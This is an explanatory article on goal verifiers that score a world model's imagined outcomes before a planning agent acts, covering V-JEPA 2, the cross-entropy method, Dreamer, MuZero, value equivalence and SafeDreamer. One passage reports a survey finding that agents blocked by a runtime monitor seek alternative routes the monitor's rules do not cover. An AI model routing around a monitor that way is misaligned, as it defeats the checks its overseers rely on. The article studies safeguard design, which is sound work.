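# Goal verifiers: scoring simulated outcomes to constrain an AI agent's plans

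## The parts of a planning agent and the job of a goal verifier

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Chess engines and some robots work this way. A reactive agent goes straight from observation to action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies many current language-model agents, which browse websites or edit code on a user's behalf, as reactive.

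A goal verifier is a separate module that engineers can add to a planning agent. It takes a predicted future and returns a score or a verdict against a goal or a safety limit. The term is not established. Designers call such modules critics, graders, guardrails, safety filters or, in Yann LeCun's plan for autonomous machines, a cost module. The designs differ considerably, but they all evaluate predictions before the agent acts.

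The prediction comes from a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and a candidate action. Repeating this step, with each predicted state and another action as the new input, produces an imagined trajectory, which is a sequence of future states for one candidate plan. World models can also simulate non-physical environments. Li and colleagues survey models that predict text, such as the web page after a click, the terminal output after a command, or a user's reply to a message.

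Predicting a camera image pixel by pixel is slow, so many world models instead predict a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an early agent of this kind. PlaNet took in colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, about 12,000 numbers each, and made its predictions in a state of roughly 230 numbers. It could score predicted states without generating images, so it could compare thousands of plans before every action. But a verifier that computes its score from the latent state cannot take into account any information lost in the compression.

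The last part is the planner, the search procedure that proposes action sequences and picks one to carry out.

### One decision, from camera to motor

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that works this way. Its developers trained the world model on under 62 hours of video of similar arms, with no labels for the task or whether the arm succeeded. A person gives the arm a job by supplying a photograph of the finished state, such as a cup in a new place.

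The camera takes a picture, and an encoder (a neural network) turns both this picture and the goal photograph into latent states. The planner proposes several hundred candidate movements of the gripper, none longer than about 13 centimetres. For each candidate, the world model predicts the resulting latent state. The scoring step then subtracts the goal's latent state from the predicted one, number by number, and adds up the absolute differences. A small total means the predicted outcome resembles the photograph. The arm carries out the first action of the best plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the procedure repeats.

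The scoring step is a goal verifier at its barest, and the planner's choice fits in one line:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \; C(\hat{s}_{1:H},\, g)$$

Here $a_{1:H}$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $\hat{s}_{1:H}$ is the trajectory the world model simulates for it, $g$ is the goal, and $C$ is the predicted cost. The planner picks the sequence whose simulated trajectory has the lowest predicted cost. Some designs instead maximise a score, which is equivalent to minimising its negative.

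The robot arm's $C$ uses only the final state of the trajectory. A plan that knocks over a glass on the way to the right position gets no extra penalty unless the broken glass appears in the last predicted state. Safety limits usually apply to the earlier states too, so the verifier has to score every step to check them.

The final photograph alone does not always give enough guidance. To have the arm pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the developers supplied three photographs in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. With these photographs, the arm succeeded with a cup in 80% of trials and with a box in 65%, averaged over two laboratories with ten trials in each.

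A plan's true cost is how far from the target it ends when the agent carries it out. The planner has access only to the predicted cost. Much of the later evidence about verifiers comes from measuring the gap between the two.

### Model-predictive control

In model-predictive control, an agent carries out the start of a plan and then plans again. The method is much older than learned world models. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) traces it to chemical engineering in the 1970s. Engineers could write a plant's safety limits, such as a maximum temperature, directly into the optimisation, so the controller checked predicted outcomes against those limits before acting. The chemical processes were also slow enough for the computers of the time to keep up. In newer systems, the model, and often the score as well, is learned in training instead of written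 by engineers as equations.

Gammelli and colleagues explain that discarding most of each plan lets new measurements correct the plan, since the world never goes quite as predicted and a new plan starts from the actual state. Zhang and Li (2026) measured the benefit in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* using PointMaze, a simulated task of moving a ball through a maze. Following one plan to the end succeeded in 77% of episodes, and replanning along the way raised that to 91%. Replanning can fix a mistake only if the agent can still undo it, as with a wrong turn in a maze but not a deleted file or spilled acid.

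The method's other weakness is that it looks only $H$ steps ahead. The textbook's example is a car approaching an obstacle at speed. If the horizon is too short, every plan looks acceptable until the car can no longer stop in time. The standard remedy is to add a penalty or a constraint on the final predicted state to account for what happens beyond the horizon.

### The cross-entropy method

Model-predictive control does not specify how the planner finds a good action sequence. Most experiments in later sections use the cross-entropy method, which is simple enough to describe using PlaNet's settings.

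The planner starts with a bell curve, centred on zero, for the action at each of the next 12 steps. It draws 1,000 action sequences from these curves, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, and scores them. It keeps the best 100, moves the centre of each curve to their average, and sets the width to match their spread. Then it draws 1,000 more from the new curves. After ten rounds, or 10,000 simulated trajectories, the curves have usually narrowed around similar plans, and the agent takes the first action of the average sequence. Hafner and colleagues also tried taking the best of 1,000 random sequences, but repeated refinement did better on all six of their simulated control tasks.

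How much an agent can search in practice depends on how fast its world model runs. The robot arm's planner scored 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, with plans one action long, and took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. With a world model that generates video, a search with a tenth as many candidates took four minutes.

As Zhang and Li point out, the plan the agent carries out is the average of the best-scored candidates, and nothing has scored that average. The version in *Progress-JEPA* (2026) adds the current average to the candidates in every round, but it returns an average computed after the last scoring, so that plan is also unscored. This rarely hurts when the scores are only used to rank plans, because the best candidates tend to be alike, but it can cause a plan to break a hard limit. If half the best candidates pass a vase on the left and half on the right, their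 average goes through the vase. A verifier with the power to veto should therefore also score the final plan.

### Rewards, critics, monitors and proof checkers

Several familiar devices resemble a goal verifier, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, so it cannot prevent the action that produced it. The distinction between a reward and a verifier's score is less clear when an agent learns to predict its rewards. PlaNet, for example, ranked plans by the sum of the rewards it predicted along each imagined trajectory, which is how a planner would use a verifier's scores.

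A critic, or value function, is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows where it fits in planning. The planner looks for the actions that maximise

$$\hat{r}_1 + \hat{r}_2 + \dots + \hat{r}_H + V(\hat{s}_H)$$

where $\hat{r}_1$ to $\hat{r}_H$ are the predicted rewards for the $H$ steps of the plan, and the critic $V$ looks at the last imagined state $\hat{s}_H$ and estimates everything after it. A critic can serve as a verifier, and in agents such as Dreamer and MuZero it carries much of the load. But its output is one number that mixes together every consequence the agent's training rewarded or punished, and nobody can open it up to change "reach the shelf" into "reach the table".

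A runtime monitor inspects only the next action. *SAGE* (2026) describes one for household robots that take their plans from a language model. Before each step, it checks the step's preconditions against the current state, and it stops the robot from picking up an object it has not yet located or putting something into a closed container. Across four language models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 such actions. The check takes little compute because it needs no simulation, but on an independent benchmark it made plans more executable without making them better at reaching the goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a more worrying problem. When a monitor blocks the direct route, the agent looks for another, which may be unsafe in ways the monitor's rules do not cover. The survey proposes checking whole stretches of a plan against the goal, which is close to what a goal verifier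 does.

A formal proof checker gives a much firmer verdict than a learned score, which has no guarantee of correctness. The checker in *SafeInferCom* (2026) classifies robot plans as unsafe, safe but failing to reach the goal, or valid. It can do this because every action has a written rule for its effects, and nothing in the planning problem is random or hidden. The checker applies these rules without error, but its verdict is only as accurate as the rules themselves.

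Exact checking no longer guarantees that a plan will work when the model is learned. *Tycho* (2026) presents an agent for the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark that writes a program to imitate each game, then checks its planned route by running that program. The check shows that the route works in the program, but not that the program is right about moves the agent has never tried, so the agent follows the route only as long as each new screen matches the predicted one. The "guaranteed safe AI" scheme, which would require proofs about a far larger world model, has the same limitation.

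### EA-WM, a verifier that looks for events

*EV-WM* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics system with a more elaborate verifier. The system was first released as EA-WM, a name that an unrelated paper also uses. Its premise is that a scene can resemble the goal picture even when the task is incomplete. For example, a drawer left open by a finger's width looks almost shut.

EA-WM therefore adds a trained network that predicts events from the imagined latent state, such as whether the object has moved, the drawer is open or the bottle is on the rack. The verifier scores these events for progress on the task, agreement with the task's rules and physical plausibility, and subtracts a penalty when the event predictions are uncertain. The planner, which uses the cross-entropy method in most of the tests, weighs this score against the older measure of resemblance to the goal.

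Wang and colleagues tested the verifier only in simulators, and the gains were modest. In PointMaze with randomly chosen goals, success rose from 90% to 94%. That figure depends on the balance between the two measures. When the verifier's score dominated, success fell to 84%, worse than with no verifier. On ten tabletop tasks, replaying recorded demonstrations succeeded 87 times in 100. This fell to 75 when the planner could replace the demonstrations with its own best-scored plans, but was 88 when it could do so only if the verifier scored the new plan clearly higher. The training labels for events came from the simulator's internal records, which would not be available in a real kitchen.

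### Why it looks like a safeguard, and what it rests on

Goal verifiers are appealing largely because they check a plan before the agent acts on it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes this kind of check as a gatekeeper that can also send a faulty plan back for repair. A penalty imposed after an accident comes too late to block or repair the plan.

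People can also inspect the target and change it. Replacing the goal photograph gives the robot arm a new task without retraining, and anyone can understand a condition like "the drawer is open". How much people can learn by inspecting the target depends on the design. The photograph is easy to look at, but the arm's verifier compares it with the prediction across about 360,000 numbers, and no one can tell by inspection which differences count as large.

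The third attraction is that a verifier can be trained separately from the planner, so it need not share flaws the planner learned in training. In practice, the separation is often partial. The robot arm's score relies on the same encoder as its world model, and EA-WM's event predictor uses the same imagined features as the planner. If those features leave out the hot stove, a separately trained verifier that relies on them will miss it too.

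The safeguard depends on a correct target, a correct prediction and a score that stays reliable under search. Zhang and Li's experiments help to show which of these is failing. They carried out the plans that a planner had considered and measured how well the score identified the best ones, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best plan and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. In PointMaze the result was 0.61. Applying the same score to the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones improved it to 0.06, so nearly all of the error came from the prediction. In Push-T, a task of pushing a block into position, the same change only improved the result from 0.58 to 0.53. Even a perfect world model would have helped little there, because resemblance to the goal image was a poor measure of success.

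Search itself also affected the score, which was clearly better on the first round of candidates, before any selection (0.39 in PointMaze and 0.31 in Push-T), than on the last. Zhang and Li explain that plans that have all survived selection by the same score are rated much alike, and the remaining differences between them are the ones the score measures worst. But a wider search also raised the share of Push-T plans that succeeded from 12.5% to 67.4%, so a builder can't assume that less search is safer.

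## How Dreamer and MuZero score imagined futures

Dreamer and MuZero are families of agents that learn a world model and learn to score the futures it predicts. Both do the scoring with a reward predictor and a critic, trained alongside the world model, rather than a separate goal verifier. Dreamer uses the scores only during training, to improve the network that picks its actions, while MuZero also uses them to search before every move.

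### Dreamer's world model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and *Nature* published the work in 2025. They ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft.

Like PlaNet, DreamerV3 makes its predictions in a latent state. This state combines a memory, $h_t$, which the model updates from the previous state and action, with a set of discrete variables, $z_t$, which describes the present moment. When the agent has a camera image, an encoder computes $z_t$ from the image and the memory. When the agent imagines a future, it has no image, so a dynamics predictor estimates $z_t$ from the memory alone. Training on recorded experience brings this estimate closer to the encoder's output.

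Three more networks take the latent state as input. A decoder reconstructs the image, a reward predictor estimates the reward, and a continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on, so that rewards after a predicted ending don't count toward the score. A predicted ending may be a success rather than an accident. In the Minecraft task, an episode ends when the player dies, but in the original version it also ended when the player succeeded by breaking diamond ore. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts a Dreamer-style model to search for situations in which a trained agent fails, had to add a failure prediction.

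Scoring an imagined future doesn't require the decoder's reconstructed images, but training the model to produce them affects what the latent state contains. As *MuDreamer* (2024) points out, reconstruction forces the latent state to carry information about the whole observation, whether or not it affects the reward. When Hafner and colleagues cut off different training signals on 14 tasks, they found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, and less on predicting rewards and values. This is useful for adding a safety check later, because the latent state has a fair chance of recording a hazard that the reward doesn't cover. A hazard a few pixels wide may still be lost, since it adds little to the reconstruction error.

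### Adding up a 15-step score

Dreamer begins each imagined trajectory from a situation in its recorded experience. The actor network chooses 15 actions in a row while the world model predicts where each one leads. In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, 15 steps cover three quarters of a second. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so the predicted rewards alone would rarely separate good behaviour from bad. Dreamer therefore also needs the critic, which estimates the rewards that would follow after the 15 steps.

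The simplest way to combine the two is the sum from the previous section with a discount, $\gamma$, a factor slightly below one that shrinks rewards the further away they are:

$$\hat{r}_1 + \gamma \hat{r}_2 + \dots + \gamma^{14}\hat{r}_{15} + \gamma^{15} V(\hat{s}_{16})$$

DreamerV3 sets $\gamma$ to 0.997, so the critic's estimate has a weight of $0.997^{15} \approx 0.956$. If the agent earns one point at every step forever, the discounted total is $1/(1-0.997)$, or about 333 points. The 15 predicted rewards contribute 14.7 points and the critic contributes the other 318.6, which is 96% of the score. The critic's share depends on when rewards arrive. If the only reward falls on step five, an accurate critic adds nothing to the sum.

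The score that Dreamer actually uses, the lambda-return, also includes the critic's estimates at the states in between. It works backwards from the last state:

$$R^\lambda_t = \hat{r}_t + \gamma \hat{c}_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right], \qquad R^\lambda_{16} = v_{16}$$

Here $\hat{c}_t$ is the continue prediction (1 if the episode goes on, 0 if it ends) and $v_t$ is the critic's estimate for state $t$. (The paper prints $v_t$ inside the bracket, but its definition of the return requires the next state's value.) The setting $\lambda$ controls how much weight the simulation gets relative to the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula becomes the simple sum above, and at $\lambda = 0$ it uses one predicted reward and the critic's estimate for the next state.

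DreamerV3 sets $\lambda$ to 0.95. If the episode never ends, the critic's estimate for the final state has a weight of about 0.47, and its estimates for the 14 states before it add up to about 0.50. The critic's total weight is therefore 0.97, slightly more than in the simple sum. The mixture reduces the effect of prediction errors late in the trajectory, but it also gives less weight to penalties predicted there. A penalty predicted at step 15 has a weight of 0.47, compared with 0.96 in the simple sum. The rest of its effect depends on whether the critic already expected it from the earlier states.

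The critic learns to predict these lambda-returns, which are largely made of its own estimates, so its errors can reinforce themselves. DreamerV3 reduces this problem by keeping the critic close to a slow-moving average of its earlier versions and by giving some weight to rewards the agent actually received. Hafner and colleagues also noticed that an untrained reward predictor and critic could predict large rewards with no basis, which delayed learning, so they initialized both to predict zero.

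The critic predicts a whole distribution of possible returns, but the lambda-return uses only the mean. This matters for safety because a plan certain to return 9 gets the same value as one that returns 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −90 in the other. The low end of the distribution would give only a partial warning, because the returns that the critic learns from already contain averages for everything beyond the horizon, so the predicted spread leaves out much of the long-run risk.

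### No check at run time

During training, Dreamer makes an action more likely if its lambda-return is above the critic's estimate, and less likely if it is below. When the agent acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". It simulates nothing at that point, so there is no plan for a verifier to score or veto. If a harmful behaviour scored well in training, the agent can carry it out unchecked.

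Dreamer still has its world model, so a builder could add a check that simulates the actor's next few actions and scores them before allowing the first. SafeDreamer, a variant covered in the next section, adds safety costs and can plan before it acts.

The Minecraft experiments also show how much a score depends on the choices of whoever wrote the reward. The agent received one point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, such as making a wooden pickaxe. It lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained the same for each heart it recovered, so one milestone was worth a hundred lost hearts. Hafner and colleagues say that they did not investigate whether the health term helped. All ten of their agents found a diamond during training. No earlier agent had done this without human examples or a hand-designed curriculum. By the end of training, they still found a diamond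 in only 0.4% of episodes.

### Dreamer 4 and a score learned from recordings

DreamerV3 practised in the real game, which kept correcting its reward predictor. Dreamer 4 had no such correction because Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They derived rewards for 20 tasks from events logged in the recordings. Dreamer 4's world model generates video using a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The lambda-return has the same form as before. The reward predictor and critic also take the current task as an input, so a person can switch the agent between the 20 tasks without retraining it.

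Because the actor practises without a real game to expose mistakes, several design choices keep the scores realistic. The current task can affect the world model's predictions only through the actions. The world model and reward predictor stay frozen while the actor practises, so practice cannot make their predictions more optimistic. A penalty keeps the actor close to a copy of itself that imitates the human players. Half of the training clips for the other parts show a player completing a task, but the world model learns its predictions only from an even sample of the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations", because a model trained mostly on successes would predict too many of them. The builder of a goal verifier could take all of these precautions.

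In training, Dreamer 4 uses only whether an action did better or worse than the critic expected, not by how much. This lets it balance tasks with very different reward scales, but it would suit a safeguard badly, because an action that leads to disaster counts no more heavily than one that falls slightly short.

In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An imitation-trained agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 made the pickaxe 11% of the time. So a score learned only from recordings can improve behaviour in the real game. People playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier model tested. But its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or change, which is a problem because the agent's task is to obtain a chain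 of items.

### MuZero's three networks

MuZero does simulate before it acts. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched through future moves in Go, chess and shogi using a program that knew the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced that program with three networks that learn together:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

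The representation network $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a hidden state $s^0$, MuZero's version of a latent state. The dynamics network $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network $f$ takes a hidden state and returns the policy prior $p$, which gives the probability of choosing each action next, and the value $v$. Because it outputs $v$, $f$ is MuZero's critic.

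MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set records for both the average and median score on 57 Atari games. Its dynamics network predicts a single outcome for each action, which suits games without chance. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a successor, Stochastic MuZero, for games with chance, such as backgammon. A verifier for the physical world would also need to predict several possible outcomes, because a single forecast can't show that a plan usually works but occasionally ends badly.

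### The tree search

To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Each simulation starts at the current hidden state and moves down the tree. At every state it takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the action's average score so far, rescaled between 0 and 1. $P$ is its probability under the policy prior, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. The second term is a bonus for actions that have a high prior probability and that the search has rarely tried.

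When the simulation reaches an action it has not tried, the dynamics network predicts the result and the prediction network scores the new state. MuZero adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value of that state, and averages the total into $Q$ for every action on the path. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, it picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried that move.

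An example shows how strongly the prior steers the search. Suppose that the search has visited a position 100 times. The leading move has 60 visits, an average score of 0.50 and a prior of 0.6, so its bonus is 0.12 and its total 0.62. An untried move with a prior of 0.01 starts with a score of zero and a bonus of 0.13, so the search passes it over. If the leading move kept its average and its share of visits, the search would not try the unlikely move until the position had about 1,600 visits, twice the whole budget for a move. (During self-play MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the current position, so that unlikely moves get an occasional chance.)

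AlphaZero also used the game's rules to exclude illegal moves throughout its search, while MuZero excludes them only at the current position. Deeper in the search tree, MuZero relies on its learned prior to give such moves low probability, and the search can continue past the end of the game. If a safety limit existed only as a learned tendency, the search would not enforce it either.

### Training on real rewards and outcomes

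For training, MuZero replays a stretch of a recorded game. It feeds the five actions that really followed into the dynamics network and compares its predictions with the record:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

Each $\ell$ measures one kind of error. The predicted reward $r^k$ should match the reward $u$ that the game paid. The prior $p^k$ should match $\pi$, the share of visits that the search gave each move. The value $v^k$ should match $z$, which in board games is the final result: a win, a draw or a loss. In Atari, $z$ adds up ten real rewards and then the search's own estimate of the rest, with a weight of $0.997^{10} \approx 0.97$. (The full formula also includes a standard penalty on large network weights.)

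MuZero learns to score imagined futures from real rewards and results. In Go, winning the game is exactly what the designers care about, so there is no gap between target and proxy.

### Value equivalence

According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero's training does not require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, or to match the true state of the environment. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy.

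Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a precise form. Take a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state. The Bellman update for the pair is the expected reward of one step plus the discounted number for the state that follows:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

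Given a set of policies and a set of functions, a model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. Two value-equivalent models can differ in every other respect.

If a delivery robot's reward depends only on the parcel reaching the door, leaving the garden gate open has no effect on any future reward. A value-equivalent model may then give "gate open" and "gate closed" the same hidden state and still predict every reward perfectly. This saves capacity for the delivery task, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the freedom to ignore irrelevant detail as an advantage. But a safety check that reads this hidden state cannot detect that the gate is open, even if a dog could escape through it.

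The definition also limits what one can infer about a model from good performance. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the exact model remains. In a finite environment with known rewards, reaching that point takes as many independent functions as there are states, and policies that together cover every action. An agent trained on one task with one gradually changing policy is far from meeting these conditions.

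### Where the scores stop being reliable

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close a trained MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic. They then gave the learned model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total from the real environment for the same actions.

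For the agent's own behaviour, the model's errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew steadily up to the lengths used in training, which were ten steps, or five in Breakout. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also badly wrong about the policies that the same agents learned later. The study reports the size of these errors but not their direction, so it doesn't show how often the model overrates an unfamiliar plan, the error that produces false accepts.

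He and colleagues next tested whether the model alone could support planning. They removed the critic from the search, scored each new state by simulating random actions from it, and gave every action the same prior. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. With the learned prior restored, planning beat following the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors were also smaller on simulated trajectories that the prior had guided. The prior therefore keeps the search among plans whose outcomes the model can predict, as well as saving time.

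In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied the full MuZero on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, Go on a small board, and making a simulated humanoid stand. They switched the tree search on and off at different points, with ten training runs per task. On their scale, 0% is an untrained agent and 100% is the full MuZero.

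| Where the agent used tree search | Median performance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in learning only) | 46.7% |
| Computing what the networks should learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, which makes MuZero more like Dreamer than it first appears. In a separate test of the finished agents on seven of the tasks, search improved performance by only 7.4 percentage points. Raising the number of simulations to 625, from the 10 to 50 used in training, left the agents 4.7 points below their normal performance. In Go, by contrast, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it performed as well as a search that used the real rules. In Atari, its gains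 levelled off at around 100 simulations.

Hamrick and colleagues then gave the finished agents a perfect simulator. This added only about 2 points, so prediction errors were not the main obstacle on most of these tasks. They also replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and doesn't use the prior. Performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, looking one step ahead at all five actions and taking the one with the highest score worked much worse than just following the prior. This is probably because the critic makes its largest errors on actions that the agent rarely takes, and breadth-first search gives those estimates as much weight as the good ones.

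The learned model failed on unfamiliar plans when He and colleagues removed the critic, and the critic also failed on them when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with the real game. The tasks are small and the agents are several years old, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger systems. The pattern probably does, since much stronger Go programs have lost to adversaries that exploit their learned evaluators, as a later section describes.

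### Using such a score as a safeguard

An engineer could read the predicted rewards and values out of either agent and reject every plan below some threshold. This would take almost no extra work, but it would work worst on unusual plans, which most need checking. MuZero's prior offers some protection by keeping the search away from such plans, but that protection disappears if the engineer connects the critic to a different planner. Hamrick and colleagues warn that where rewards are rare, any planner that relies on the critic without the prior will run into the same errors. The basic cross-entropy method is such a planner. A later section shows how searching hard leads a planner to exploit flaws in a learned simulator.

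The score is also a weak check on the world model because the critic uses the same features as the model, as does EA-WM's event predictor. MuZero even trains its model and critic through a single hidden state. A verifier with its own encoder and training data is more likely to catch the world model's errors.

True scores are also harder to get for harms than for games. A game of Go ends with a winner and Atari games display points, but no environment provides a score when a robot leaves a gate open or an office assistant deletes the wrong file. Someone has to define the harm and label examples of it. An agent that learns by trial and error, as DreamerV3 and MuZero do, would also have to cause some accidents before it could learn to predict them. Dreamer 4 avoids this by learning from recordings, but only for events that somebody logged.

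Information missing from the hidden state is the easiest of these problems to fix. By the reasoning of Grimm and colleagues, a model that must also predict a measure of harm cannot ignore what the harm depends on. A builder would therefore give the world model an extra output for harm and train the hidden state on it from the start. Adding the output to a finished MuZero may be too late, since no later network can recover what the hidden state has discarded. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, trains each predicted hidden state to match the encoding of the next real observation. This should make predictions more consistent, but the encoder could still discard information about the gate.

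Adding a decoder like Dreamer's is a broader remedy because it preserves information about hazards that nobody thought to label. When Hamrick and colleagues added one to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate and the agent performed about as well as before on their tasks.

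## Ranking, penalising and vetoing plans

A planner that receives predictions of both success and harm needs a rule for using them. It can rank candidate plans by predicted success alone, as the robot arm ranks them by resemblance to the goal photograph. It can also subtract a penalty for predicted harm from each plan's score. Alternatively, the verifier can veto every plan above a risk limit, but then the agent needs a fallback for when no plan passes.

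### Three plans for fetching a cup

Suppose a robot has to take a cup from a shelf crowded with glasses. Plan A reaches straight through the glasses, plan B goes around them, and plan C approaches slowly from the far end. The world model predicts each plan's chance of success and its chance of breaking a glass. The last three columns show the chance of success minus $w$ times the chance of breakage, for three values of the weight $w$.

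| Plan | Success | Breakage | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 5$ | $w = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.08 | **0.91** | 0.55 | −3.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.895 | **0.85** | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

Plan A ranks first by success. A veto at 0.05 removes A and leaves B as the best plan. With a penalty of weight $w$, B beats A only if $0.90 - 0.01w > 0.95 - 0.08w$, so $w$ must be above about 0.71. When $w$ is above 30, C ranks first.

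Ranking is the least demanding rule because it only needs the scores to put the plans in the right order, even if the numbers mean nothing by themselves. But it can account for harm only if the scores already reflect it.

A penalty requires measuring success and harm on a common scale, and the weight sets how much extra success makes up for a given harm. At $w = 1$, the builder accepts one extra broken glass for each extra successful fetch. Any difference in risk, however small, changes a plan's score, but enough predicted success can outweigh the penalty. If A is the only plan available, the robot carries it out whatever the weight.

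A veto would stop the robot in that case, and the builder can set the limit without weighing a broken glass against a plan's benefits. But a veto ignores all differences below the limit, so it depends on accurate predictions close to that limit. If the world model predicted a risk of 0.045 for A instead of 0.08, A would pass the veto and the planner would choose it. With a penalty weight of 5 instead of a veto, the planner would still choose B.

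Neither rule caps the harm over many tasks. If each fetch carries an independent 1% risk, a robot that always follows plan B has a 63% chance of breaking at least one glass in 100 fetches.

### SafeDreamer

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) combined a limit with a penalty. They gave DreamerV3 a second predictor and a second critic, which estimate safety costs instead of rewards. A safety cost is a number the simulator outputs when the robot does something hazardous, such as hitting an obstacle.

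SafeDreamer's planner uses the cross-entropy method, with extra candidates from an actor that has learned only to earn reward. For each simulated plan, it estimates the safety cost of a whole episode by extending the plan's average:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat{d}_t$$

Here $\hat{d}_t$ is the predicted safety cost at step $t$, $H$ is the plan length and $L$ is the episode length. The formula leaves out a discount factor. Test episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so a single collision with a safety cost of 1 in a 15-step plan would count as a safety cost of about 67. When the limit is near zero, the planner rejects almost any plan with a predicted collision.

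If enough plans fall below the limit, the planner discards the others and ranks the safe ones by reward. If too few do, it ranks all the candidates by safety cost, lowest first. The fallback is therefore the least harmful plan the search has found, which may still be harmful. After the last round, the agent draws its action from the final bell curves without checking it against the limit.

A second version of SafeDreamer also subtracts a penalty for long-run safety cost when it ranks the safe plans. The critic supplies the estimate beyond the horizon. A third version doesn't plan at run time at all, and instead trains the actor with the penalty. Both adjust the weight automatically, using the Lagrangian method from constrained optimisation:

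$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w \ge 0}\; R(\pi) - w\,\big[D(\pi) - b\big]$$

$R$ and $D$ are the expected reward and safety cost of a policy $\pi$, and $b$ is the limit on $D$. Roughly, the weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while it stays below. The builder doesn't have to guess the weight, but the limit applies only to the average safety cost. In the shelf example, a limit of 0.05 would allow a robot to follow plan A 57% of the time and plan B otherwise, because it would break glasses at an average rate just under 0.05. A veto at 0.05 would never allow plan A.

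Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach places, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles. On five tasks with camera input, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent based on the first Dreamer, and scored 94.3% lower on the measure of safety violations. The version that achieved this doesn't plan at run time, so the result is evidence for training with a penalty, not for checking plans before acting.

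With moving obstacles, planning at run time earned more reward than the trained actor, perhaps because the planner could respond to each new position. The trained actor did better in the box-pushing task, where the best method was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The actor learned this method, but the planners rarely found it among their short candidate plans.

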